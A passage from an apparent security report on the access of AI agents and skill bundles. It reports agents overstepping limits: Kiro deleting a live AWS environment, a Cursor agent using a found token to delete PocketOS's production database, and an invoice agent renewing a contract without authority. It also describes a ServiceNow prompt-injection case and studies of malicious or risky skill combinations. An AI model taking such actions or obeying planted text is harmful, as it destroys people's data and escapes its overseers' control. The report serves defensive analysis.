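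Better documentation helps administrators who read it before publishing an agent, but a company whose agents already share a team benefits only if someone goes back and checks them.

### The defaults since then

ServiceNow has tightened its default controls on an agent's permissions, but it still seems to group together agents published to the same assistant. The table compares AppOmni's account with ServiceNow's later documentation.

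| Setting | AppOmni, November 2025 | ServiceNow's later documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Both available models support discovery | An OpenAI model on Azure servers that ServiceNow manages |
| Grouping | Automatic for agents on the same assistant | Agents enabled in Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot, should appear in one default workflow |
| Discoverable | On when a customer publishes the agent | The administrator chooses the assistants where the agent is discoverable |
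| Rights | Those of the user who starts the interaction | Still the user's, but normally limited to an approved list of roles |
| Approval | Set for each tool | Still set for each tool |

The model row comes from ServiceNow's *Set up Now Assist AI agents*. AppOmni named Now LLM as the default, but ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* already listed Azure OpenAI in October 2025. This difference didn't affect the attack, because both models supported agent discovery. ServiceNow still says the Orchestrator chains tasks among several agents and has a mode for when one agent needs another's help.

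ServiceNow's *Verify AI agent is enabled in Virtual Agent*, a short checking procedure from March 2026, suggests that automatic grouping continues, although it doesn't cover teams or specify which agents in the workflow can call on each other. It is also unclear whether an agent still starts as discoverable, because ServiceNow's guidance describes what the switch does but not its default setting. Agents that developers build with ServiceNow's software kit do go to both the Now Assist panel and Virtual Agent by default.

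The biggest change is the limit on rights, which ServiceNow calls role masking or role filtering. Its *Now Assist AI agents release notes* list the feature as new in the fourth patch of the Zurich release. An agent that runs as its user gets only the user's roles that are also on the agent's approved list. According to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*, such agents must have a list, though an administrator with sufficient rights can override the requirement. AppOmni doesn't mention role masking and may have tested before ServiceNow introduced it.

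Beginning with the Australia release, newly activated instances (customers' own copies of the platform) also block access to any agent that has no explicit rule on who may start it. Customers who upgrade from an older release have to opt in. This default is sensible, but it wouldn't have stopped the ticket attack, because the administrator used in that attack was allowed to start both agents.

As of 14 August 2026, ServiceNow's documentation again includes the record agent, which may have been missing only briefly. *Record management AI agent* describes an agent that fetches a record, shows it to the user and makes changes only if the user approves. Agents from other companies can't use it by default. The description doesn't specify whether the platform enforces the approval or the agent is merely instructed to ask for it, and planted text could override an instruction more easily than a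 platform control.

### What the remedies would prevent

AppOmni recommends separating agents into teams that each contain only what one task needs. With that separation, the Orchestrator in the demonstration would have found no agent able to copy the other ticket. If the categorising agent's tools do no more than its job requires, the planted text could at worst have led it to choose the wrong category. This protection doesn't depend on a filter recognising the text or on the administrator noticing anything.

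However, separating agents makes each assistant less capable. An administrator who wants to categorise a ticket and then correct its description might have to use two assistants, or have someone build a workflow that joins the two steps safely. ServiceNow lets administrators choose which assistants can use each agent, so a company can separate its agents without new software, but it has to maintain that separation as it adds more.

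Separate teams also don't help when a single agent has both abilities. ServiceNow's "Email action and information" agent can both extract details from emails and send them. An outsider could try to misuse it by sending an email, without involving any other agent. AppOmni acknowledges that an attacker may still be able to misuse whatever tools a team contains.

Supervised execution requires a person to approve a tool's action before it happens. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* recommends it for sensitive or critical actions, and AppOmni recommends it for sending email and for reading, creating, updating or deleting records. Supervised execution would give the administrator a chance to stop the copying, but how good a chance depends on which tools the company supervises.

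If the agent needed approval only for changes, she would see a request to update the ticket she had just asked it to process. She would catch the attack only if she noticed that the new description belonged to another ticket. Requiring approval for reads would give her an earlier and much clearer warning, because she would see a request to read an unrelated ticket. But it would also interrupt every ordinary task that involves looking up a record, and people easily approve frequent prompts without reading them. Agents that run without a user present would have to wait until someone was available.

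ServiceNow has a property that makes agents run autonomously even where a tool requires supervision, so a company that relies on supervision should also check this setting. It was off by default in the October 2025 reference, and AppOmni advises leaving it off.

Narrower agents would limit the damage, although role masking alone might not have prevented the main demonstration. In ServiceNow's August documentation, the record agent has two data-access roles, including "itil", the platform's standard role for support staff. Without the administrator role, the agent shouldn't be able to make someone else an administrator. But support staff can normally read and update other people's tickets, so an agent with their rights could still copy one ticket into another.

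Roles grant access to kinds of record, but the categorising task involved only one ticket. A company could instead build a tool that works only on the ticket the administrator has open, with the program setting the ticket number so that the agent can't change it. The agent then couldn't use the tool to fetch another ticket, even if it followed the planted text. This would take more development work, and the company would need other tools for jobs that involve several tickets, such as finding duplicates.

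The strictest setting turns off agents in Virtual Agent, which then only answers questions. This closes the route through Virtual Agent but removes the automation the company bought the agents for.

AppOmni also recommends monitoring, which AgentGuard does. This means comparing the original request with the tools the agents used. A request to categorise one ticket shouldn't involve reading a second ticket and rewriting the first one's description, so this attack ought to be easy to spot. An alert after the copying would be too late to keep the description secret, but it could lead the company to delete the copy and look for others.

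Customers can do some of this without buying another product. ServiceNow's platform stores agents' messages, plans and tool use in tables, and the tool-use records remain available for 13 months. Its built-in alarms for runaway agents are less useful here because they are triggered by repeated activity, and one copied ticket would probably not set them off.

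## Failures without an attacker: an agent uses access nobody meant for the task

In the LayerX and ServiceNow demonstrations, someone planted text for an agent to read. But an agent can also misuse its access when nobody is trying to mislead it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, gives a hypothetical example. A company's invoice agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription so it can keep processing invoices.

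The company may allow payments to this vendor and payments of this size. But the renewal is a new contract, and nobody asked the agent to agree to one. OpenAI expects that an employee in the same position would recognise the new commitment and refer it to someone else. Conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. The agent may infer that renewing helps with the invoices, and pay for the renewal.

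The example shows the difference between technical permission, which is what a company's systems allow the agent to do, and authority for a task, which is what the company has agreed to have done. Employees often have more permission than authority too. An accounts clerk may be able to pay any approved vendor but know from her job description or experience that she doesn't sign contracts. The payment service checks permission but usually has no record of the task, so it can't determine whether a payment is part of the task.

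Some companies would want the agent to renew the subscription, and they can authorize it to do so in advance, perhaps up to a certain price. Without that authority, the agent should ask a manager, which causes little disruption if the subscription hasn't lapsed yet.

Two similar reported events involved deletions instead of payments. The agents were coding agents, which have general tools for running commands and editing files. As far as the reports show, neither event involved a department bundle like the sales plugins described earlier.

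### The AWS disruption of December 2025

On 20 February 2026, the Financial Times linked a disruption at AWS to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, attributes the following account to four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system runs, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

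Rebuilding from scratch is often a sensible way to get rid of a bad configuration on a test system, but on a live system customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished. The public accounts don't describe the problem the engineers wanted Kiro to solve.

According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires for such changes.

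Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. In other replies, quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

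These accounts conflict less than the argument over blame suggests. Amazon's statement doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper also reports that the permissions were broad. An engineer with the same role could have caused the same damage by hand, as Amazon says, but would have had to decide to do it. Here, Kiro reportedly made that decision. A company that gives an agent all of an operator's access is relying on the agent to be as cautious as the operator.

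Amazon also says that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it takes any action. The public accounts don't show whether someone had changed that setting or an engineer approved the deletion when Kiro requested it. If an engineer did approve it, they may not have realised how long the service would be down.

Neither side mentions any lost data. Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This rule is consistent with either an engineer's mistake or an agent's, since a second reviewer can catch both, although The Decoder finds it hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of user error.

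The evidence for a wider pattern at Amazon is weaker. AWS employees told the Financial Times about a second outage, involving the Amazon Q Developer tool. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was systems that let a user error have a "broader impact than it should have".

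### PocketOS and the token for web domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database, which was hosted by Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) gives the date as 24 April 2026.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account on X the next day. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes this sequence:

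1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the sign-in details.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
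4. It sent Railway a single delete command. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume that held the live database, which took nine seconds.

Crane says he did not know the token could delete data and would never have stored it if he had. Some critics replied that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. According to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." That may be true, but the agent could read the file containing the token, so the token was in effect part of its access. Like the stored connections discussed earlier, the token worked for whoever held it. A list of the agent's connectors might not have shown that it could reach Railway.

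When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model generates such an explanation afterwards, and the explanation may not describe what led to the command. The agent also quoted a rule it had supposedly broken, but that rule covers destructive commands in git, a system for tracking changes to code, and doesn't mention storage at a hosting company.

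Crane says his project also had its own safety rules. A better-worded rule might have helped, but he argues that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

Railway kept the volume's backups with the volume, so the deletion removed them too, and PocketOS's most recent usable copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

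Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed on 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". The loss of three months of bookings in the early reports was therefore temporary, though it still caused disruption.

### How the companies responded

Railway's reply, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, accepts some of the blame. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but deletions through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately and couldn't be undone. Railway keeps separate disaster backups, and Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

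Railway's staff could already have seen the problem in the API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee explained that API deletions were immediate and permanent. PocketOS got its data back, but a customer who had read that answer wouldn't have expected to.

Crane says every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has full control, but Abdelwahab says Railway also offers tokens for a single workspace or project, which can be limited to one environment. Abdelwahab admits that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose. If Abdelwahab is right about the narrower tokens, Crane overstates the problem. But those tokens still seem to limit only where a program can act, not what it can do there, so a token for managing domains in production might still have been able to delete the production database.

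Crane also blames Cursor, which advertises protections in its documentation against commands that could destroy production systems. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, so it was unclear why those protections hadn't stopped the command.

Using a newer model may not prevent this kind of mistake. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data.

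### Why a scanner would have found nothing

None of these failures needed malicious content that a vendor's scanner or prompt injection filter could have found. A genuine renewal notice could set off the invoice agent, Kiro was making changes that engineers had asked for, and Cursor's agent used a working token with a documented command. OpenAI's guide recommends scanning each skill but warns that a scan doesn't replace checking where the skill came from or enforcing limits while it runs.

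A different kind of scanner, which looks for passwords and keys left in files, might have found Crane's token. Someone would still have had to recognise the danger, but Crane thought the token could only be used to manage domains.

An automated check on the agent's actions would have had a better chance, because the command contained the word "volumeDelete". But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a check on the agent's side might not have been able to determine whether the volume held test data or a company's live bookings. Railway was in a much better position to find out.

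### Limits at the affected service

OpenAI advises companies to place controls "as close as possible to the effect they limit", for example by having payment systems enforce a maximum amount. A maximum wouldn't help in OpenAI's invoice example, because the amount may be within the limit. The payment system would have to check something that connects the payment to the task, such as a purchase order that an employee has approved.

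The table shows limits that would have changed each outcome, along with what the agent could still have done.

| Case | Limit at the affected service | What the agent could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | The payment system pays only against an approved purchase order | Ask an employee to renew the subscription |
| AWS | A second engineer must approve changes to production | Propose deleting the environment |
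| PocketOS | The token works only for domains | Remove PocketOS's web domains |
| PocketOS | Deletion becomes final only after 48 hours | Take the database offline until someone restored it |

These limits work whether the request comes from an agent, a script or an engineer, and they don't depend on the model following an instruction. But peer review slows urgent repairs and helps only if the reviewer can see what a change will do. Even a token restricted to managing domains allows changes that can take a company's website offline.

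Railway chose the delay, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that API deletions could be undone for 48 hours. It said the company made the change after an agent deleted a production database. The delay seems to work in practice. In a later support thread, meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer thought the delete command was broken because the volume was still there. Railway explained that the volume was in its 48-hour window and that it had emailed the customer a link to restore it.

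Abdelwahab's claim that the PocketOS problem "can't happen moving forward" is too strong. The 48-hour delay prevents one command from destroying the data immediately, but the rental companies might still have had an outage, and someone has to notice before the delay ends. Crane noticed almost at once, but a delay that starts on a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, when many small companies have nobody at work.

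Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent can easily type a name, though, and one with a mail connector might be able to answer the email. A message to a person's phone would be safer. But Railway's customers also use the API for automated scripts, and a script that had to wait for a person could fail overnight. Delaying the deletion protects the data without stopping those scripts.

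### How far the lesson carries over to bundles

A department bundle usually gives an agent less freedom than a coding agent has. An agent with only remote connectors can use only the tools those connectors provide, so it couldn't have searched a developer's files for a token or written its own command to Railway. The PocketOS failure is therefore most relevant to bundles that contain scripts or local programs, and to agents that can read files on an employee's computer.

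Abdelwahab recommends that customers use Railway's own MCP server, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed list of tools, and claims that this list makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". The ServiceNow case gives reason to doubt this, because one agent's ready-made tools were enough to copy a private ticket to the wrong person. Railway also publishes skills that explain how its platform works, which might stop an agent from guessing wrongly about staging, but these are instructions that an agent may not follow.

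Kiro's reported decision to delete and recreate something applies more easily to the sales employee's agent. Suppose she asks it to correct a company name in the customer database. The connector can't edit that field, but it can create and delete records. The agent creates a new record with the right name and deletes the old one, along with five years of notes about the customer. She is allowed to delete records, so the database accepts the deletion.

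The AWS and PocketOS events show that an agent may take such a shortcut, but they don't show how often this happens, because news outlets don't report the cases where an agent meets an obstacle and stops to ask. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the published replies contain no figures.

The company can still protect the notes without knowing how likely the mistake is. It could block the connector's delete tool, which the sales team may rarely need, or use a database that keeps deleted records for a month. If employees need to delete records through the agent, the database is the better option, provided the agent can't also permanently erase the deleted records.

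## What studies of published skills found about undeclared access

The incidents described so far came to light because something went wrong or a researcher deliberately caused a failure, so they can't show how many published skills would enable an agent to do similar damage. In 2026 several research teams scanned skills in bulk to find out. Almost all of those skills came from community marketplaces, where nearly anyone can publish, so the rates don't apply to the bundles that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft choose for their own directories.

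### Risky patterns in 31,132 skills

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) covers two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which gather skills from public code repositories without requiring a security review. The team collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions, skills not written in English, and 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared. Removing this last group may have lowered the share of skills found to have problems, since platforms and users probably take down malicious skills more often than harmless ones.

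The team's scanner, SkillScan, works in three stages:

1. A rule-based program searches the instructions and scripts for fixed patterns, such as code that reads environment variables or a command that downloads a script and runs it at once.
2. LLM Guard, an open-source set of text classifiers, looks for signs that fixed patterns miss, such as invisible characters or disguised code.
3. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads every skill that either program picked out and decides whether it is vulnerable. It needs more confidence to overturn a finding of the rule-based program than to confirm one.

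The first two stages picked out 12,847 skills, and 8,126 of these, or 26.1% of all skills, remained after the third. SkillScan found data exfiltration patterns in 13.3% of all skills, privilege escalation in 11.8%, supply-chain risks in 7.4% and prompt injection in 0.7%. Some skills had several of these.

These category names sound worse than much of what the scanner finds. "Data exfiltration" includes any script that sends data to a fixed web address, which a backup skill has to do. "Privilege escalation" includes asking for more permissions than the task seems to need. About half of the flagged skills had only low-severity patterns, such as not specifying a software library's version.

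Another 5.2% of all skills had a high-severity pattern, which Liu and colleagues say strongly suggests malicious intent. But when they read the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in 23. They also ran 25 skills that the scanner had flagged with the highest confidence, and 72% behaved in a way an attacker could exploit. A pattern is therefore a good reason to read a skill, but it doesn't prove that the author meant harm or that anyone has exploited the weakness.

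SkillScan flagged 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of those without, so skills with scripts were about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. The paper's abstract says they are "2.12× more likely" to contain vulnerabilities, but 2.12 is a ratio of odds. The odds of being flagged were 0.68 (40.6 / 59.4) for skills with scripts and 0.32 (24.2 / 75.8) for those without, a ratio of about 2.1.

By these rates, skills without scripts still make up about four-fifths of the flagged ones, because almost nine in ten skills had no script. A company that reviewed only skills with scripts would miss most of the skills SkillScan flagged.

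### Correcting the 26.1%

To test SkillScan, two security researchers labelled 200 skills without seeing the scanner's results. They judged 63 to be vulnerable. SkillScan flagged 60, including 52 of those 63. Its precision, the share of flagged skills that were vulnerable, was 86.7%. Its recall, the share of vulnerable skills that it flagged, was 82.5%.

A simple correction removes the false alarms and then adds back the missed cases:

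- 26.1% × 0.867 = 22.6% of all skills correctly flagged
- 22.6% / 0.825 = 27.4% of all skills vulnerable

This works only if precision and recall are the same across all 31,132 skills as in the sample. Precision is more likely to differ, because it depends on how common vulnerable skills are. If they are rarer in the full collection, false alarms make up a larger share of what the scanner flags. The sample wasn't random. Half came from each marketplace, although skills.rest supplied 64% of the full collection, and the team chose skills to vary in length and in whether they had scripts. In the sample, 31.5% of skills were vulnerable, probably a higher share than in the full collection.

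Liu and colleagues use a correction that doesn't use precision. SkillScan wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 harmless skills in the sample, or 5.8%. Subtracting that rate from both the 26.1% and the recall, then dividing the first result by the second, gives 20.3 / 76.7, or 26.5%. False alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out in either calculation.

Neither result is precise enough to report to a decimal place. The labellers at first disagreed about 34 of the 200 skills. The paper also gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points for precision. That would be right for 200 observations, but precision is calculated from only the 60 flagged skills, so the margin should be nearer nine points. The paper's overall range of 23–30% is a better guide. Even a perfect correction would only estimate how many skills these researchers would call vulnerable, and they used that word for careless code as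 well as malware.

### What a scan can establish

Confirmed malware seems to be much rarer. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the same researchers later collected 98,380 skills, ran the 4,287 that looked suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 600 of the skills collected. The true share could be higher, because the researchers didn't run the skills that looked harmless.

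Scanners can also disagree without any of them being wrong, because they check for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three scanners that check skills on ClawHub, a public registry for the OpenClaw agent. VirusTotal combines the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines, which mostly look for known malware. A static scanner looks for dangerous code and text. SkillSpector uses a language model to assess what a skill's instructions could lead an agent to do, and its warnings often reflect how much damage a skill could cause rather than signs of abuse. A skill that manages a company's cloud servers could pass the antivirus check and still deserve a SkillSpector warning.

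A marketplace that labels its skills only as "scanned" does not tell users which of these questions the scan covered. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) similarly warns that a catalogue claims more than a scan can support when it presents scanned skills as vetted.

### Access without malice

Pandey and colleagues tried to measure malice and access separately. In July and August 2026 they scanned 6,309 listings, 3,947 from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub. They left out the most popular skills, which already get scrutiny, and those that hardly anyone installs. A language model read every file in each package and listed the capabilities it found evidence for. The team then ran all but three of the skills in an isolated environment, and for most of them a second model assessed the record of the run.

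| Capability found in the package | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands | 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Contacting outside services | 31% |
| Using credentials | 13% |

Seven in ten listings had at least one capability that the team classed as elevated. About 10% met all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta on their own. Only 5.4% were judged malicious or suspicious, and the largest group of threats was openly offered hacking tools.

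Of the 1,621 listings with high or critical exposure, 1,306 had a benign verdict. A marketplace that checks only for malice would accept all 1,306, and it would probably be right to accept most of them, since useful skills often need broad access. The company installing a skill still has to decide whether it wants an agent with that access.

Evidence of a capability in a package doesn't show that an agent will use it. In the test runs, the team recorded shell use for only about one listing in twelve. That figure is hard to interpret because the team also ran the agent without the skill for a smaller group of listings, and the agent still used the shell every time.

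Metano Labs, where several of the researchers work, built the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it. The team read in full 140 randomly chosen listings rated benign and found no missed threats. That check supports the malice verdicts, but it doesn't test whether the model identified capabilities correctly.

### The optional list of allowed tools

The skill format's `allowed-tools` field lists tools that a skill's author wants the agent to use without asking. According to Pandey and colleagues, the list removes the confirmation prompts for those tools in Claude Code but, despite the field's name, leaves every other tool available.

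Suppose a sales skill lists only a file-reading tool, but its instructions also include running a script that uploads meeting notes. The agent can still run the script, subject to whatever approval the employee's settings require.

Few authors use the field. Of the 6,061 listings whose header the team could read, 770 declared any tools, or 12.7%. The team compared these lists with the capabilities in the packages:

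- 457 lists, or 59%, left out something the package could do.
- 304 lists, or 39%, included something the package didn't seem to need.
- 166 lists, or 22%, matched.

The first two groups overlap because 157 lists erred in both directions. On the ClawHub marketplace, 88% of the lists left something out, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

Pandey and colleagues describe the 59% as understating what a skill can do. That is a fair warning to reviewers who read the list as a statement of permissions. But leaving out the shell may be the safer choice, because the agent then has to ask before using it. Listing too much removes prompts the user might have wanted, so the 304 lists in the second group are more worrying than the 457 in the first.

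The skill's author writes the list, and nothing in the format checks it against the package. Even a complete and accurate list wouldn't describe the skill's access, because the format has no checkable way to declare that a skill reads credentials or environment variables. Permission to use a shell also covers almost anything the user's account can do, including running programs the list doesn't mention.

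### SkillProbe and links between skills

Liu and colleagues left chains of skills out of their study, and Pandey and colleagues profiled each listing separately. In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for risks that arise when an agent passes one skill's output to another.

SkillProbe first checks each skill for malicious patterns and compares its documentation with its code. A language model then tags the skill for the risky output it can produce and the sensitive ways it uses input. Nine rules specify which combinations of tags are dangerous. For example, one rule covers pairing a skill that outputs credentials with one that sends data to an outside service. Another covers pairing a skill that passes on unchecked outside text with one that runs commands, which is roughly how LayerX's calendar attack worked.

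Twenty skills can form more than a million sets, too many to test one by one. With the tags, SkillProbe only has to compare each of the 20 skills with nine rules, which takes 180 checks.

Guo and colleagues ran SkillProbe on the 2,500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub as of 16 March 2026. It approved nearly 70% of them, marked 30.4% as needing further review, and found at least one risk link in 499. The abstract's figure of over 90% that "failed to pass rigorous auditing" counts every skill with any finding, however minor.

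The paper also presents a network in which 75,373 links join all 499 skills. The network links two skills when they share a type of risk, not when one produces what the other would misuse, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that any two of them could easily set off an attack together. Two skills that both output credentials get a link even if neither can send anything. About 255 skills that share one type of risk would produce some 32,000 links among themselves, close to the number the paper reports for data exfiltration.

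Guo and colleagues didn't test SkillProbe's accuracy on skills whose correct classification was already known. They ran eight language models on the same 20 popular skills, and the models marked between 5% and 45% of them for further review. The large scan used Nex-N1, which had marked only 10%, so a stricter model might have found considerably more. SkillProbe also can't detect a combination that its nine rules don't cover. It is a sensible way to choose which combinations to examine, but its counts are weak evidence of how many would cause harm.

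### Pairs of skills that each passed a check

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used text patterns to assign up to eight capabilities to each of 1,520 ClawHub skills. They defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and contacting an outside service, and set aside 869 skills that each matched a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of these pairs matched a forbidden combination when the two skills' capabilities were combined. A person checked a sample of the pairs.

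That rate is far too high to use as a measure of risk, because the text patterns match almost any mention of a capability. A web address in a skill's documentation can count as network access. The researchers therefore had two language models assess 200 of the matches, with a person making the final decision. Weighted by how common each combination was, 18.2% of the matches were valid, with a margin from 11% to 27%.

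Multiplying 22.25% by 0.182 gives an estimate that about 4% of pairs are risky. This assumes that when a pair matches several combinations, the matches are all valid or all invalid. It also depends on one reviewer, who saw the models' answers before deciding. If the estimate is roughly right, someone who installed 20 of these skills at random would have 190 pairs, about eight of them risky. But people don't choose skills at random, and a team that needs both file access and outside services may have more risky pairs.

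Wang and colleagues then tested whether agents would act on such a combination. They gave models a pair of skills and directly asked them to download a script and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and ran the script in 36. In a smaller repeat test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, while Claude Opus 4.7 usually issued the download command without running the script.

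However, the risky combination of skills did not make models more willing to comply in a control test. Six other models received the same request, and only the installed skills varied. They complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 with an unrelated pair and 11 with the risky pair. But the test used an openly dangerous request, whereas an unplanned combination usually starts with an ordinary one.

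### Harmless skills, ordinary requests

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*. Each of their 150 main test cases pairs a skill that can only find things with one that can change them. For example, one skill might list shared files and the other might change who can open them. In the neutral version of the test, the wording describes a legitimate task and doesn't tell the agent to combine the skills harmfully.

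The researchers ran each case five times per model in a simulated environment. They counted a success only if the agent used the second skill to make a harmful change to the same item it had found with the first. This is stricter than checking the model's output for a statement that it will do something.

Across nine models, agents with both skills made the harmful change in 33.6% of trials, compared with 0% for agents with only the finding skill and 1.4% for those with only the changing skill. This difference is largely expected, because the harmful change requires both skills almost by definition. The 33.6% rate is more informative, because the agents could have used both skills without causing harm. With both skills, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. A later version isn't necessarily safer, as the rate was 4.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.1% for GPT-5.5.

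In another test, a review skill endorsed a harmful skill before the agent decided whether to install it. The endorsement raised the average installation rate across five models from about 1% of trials to 84%. A further test asked models to approve risky requests after reading either unrelated material or another skill's favourable advice, which did not authorise anything. The table shows results for the five models that took all three tests.

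| Model | Harmful change using both skills | Harmful installation after an endorsement | Risky approvals: unrelated material / favourable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% / 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% / 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5% / 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0% / 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4% / 47.3% |

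Claude Opus 4.5 never made the harmful change in the first test but always accepted the endorsement in the second. A company that tested its agent on only one kind of combination could easily misjudge the risk. The endorsement result is also a reason for caution with skills that review other skills, since an agent may treat a favorable review as permission.

Xie and colleagues designed the cases to contain a harmful path, so the percentages don't predict how often an employee's agent would cause harm. The simulated environment also leaves out many of the approval prompts and access rules that a company might have. Even so, the study is the strongest experimental evidence here that individually harmless skills can cause harm together, because it measured what agents did after ordinary requests.

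### The missing measurements of vendor bundles

None of these studies reports a rate for bundles curated by OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Wang and colleagues list vendor marketplaces among the places that still need separate study. The 2,500 skills in the SkillProbe scan included some official selections, but Guo and colleagues give no separate result for them.

The nearest comparison is in *Technical Report* (2026), which analyzed threats from published skills. Its detectors reported critical problems in up to 10.9% of all skills on ClawHub, but it found almost none among the top 100 skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. However, this compares the most popular skills on one marketplace with all the skills on another, and popularity isn't the same as a vendor's review. Up to 9% of the popular skills still had weaknesses an attacker might use, such as careless handling of credentials.

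Rates found in one community marketplace don't even apply well to another. *Context Matters* (2026), which covers 238,180 skills, found scripts in 44.1% of those on ClawHub but only 11.8% to 15.7% of those from the paper's other sources.

Vendor review probably reduces the share of malicious skills. It seems less likely to reduce risky combinations, because a sales bundle is useful when it combines customer records, incoming mail and a way to reply. Pandey and colleagues also found that more popular skills were somewhat more likely to carry risk on both marketplaces, perhaps because people prefer skills that do more.

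The scanning methods would also need to change, because they examine the files in a package, which show little about the access a vendor bundle gets through its connectors. To measure that access, researchers would have to install the bundles, connect test accounts and record which tools the agent could then use together.

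## How to review a bundle's combinations: a worked example

A company can do a small version of this work for a bundle it wants to install. In its August 2026 guide for security managers, OpenAI tells organisations to review each capability "alone and in combination". It names two combinations to look for: access to sensitive data with a way to send it out, and a command shell with unrestricted internet access. OpenAI doesn't describe a method for finding others, but a company can use a list of tools and some multiplication to make good progress on finding combinations that could leak data.

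### Eight tools and 36 paths

Suppose the sales employee's company is considering a bundle with four connectors (mail, calendar, customer records and files), each with two tools. A reviewer marks which of the three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta each tool meets.

| Tool | Reads outsider-written text | Reads private data | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | |
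| Send mail | | | Yes |
| Read calendar | Yes | Yes | |
| Send invitation | | | Yes |
| Read customer record | Yes | Yes | |
| Update customer record | | | |
| Read file | | Yes | |
| Create share link | | | Yes |
| **Total** | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A leak that starts with prompt injection needs a tool from each column. The agent reads an outsider's instruction with one of three tools, gets private data with one of four, and sends it out with one of three. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 paths. Nine of them need only two tools because the agent uses the same tool to read the instruction and get the private data, as when it reads a stranger's email and then searches the rest of the mailbox.

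Only two of the 36 paths stay within a single connector. In one, the agent reads and sends mail, and in the other it reads the calendar and sends an invitation. A company that reviewed the four connectors separately would miss the other 34 paths.

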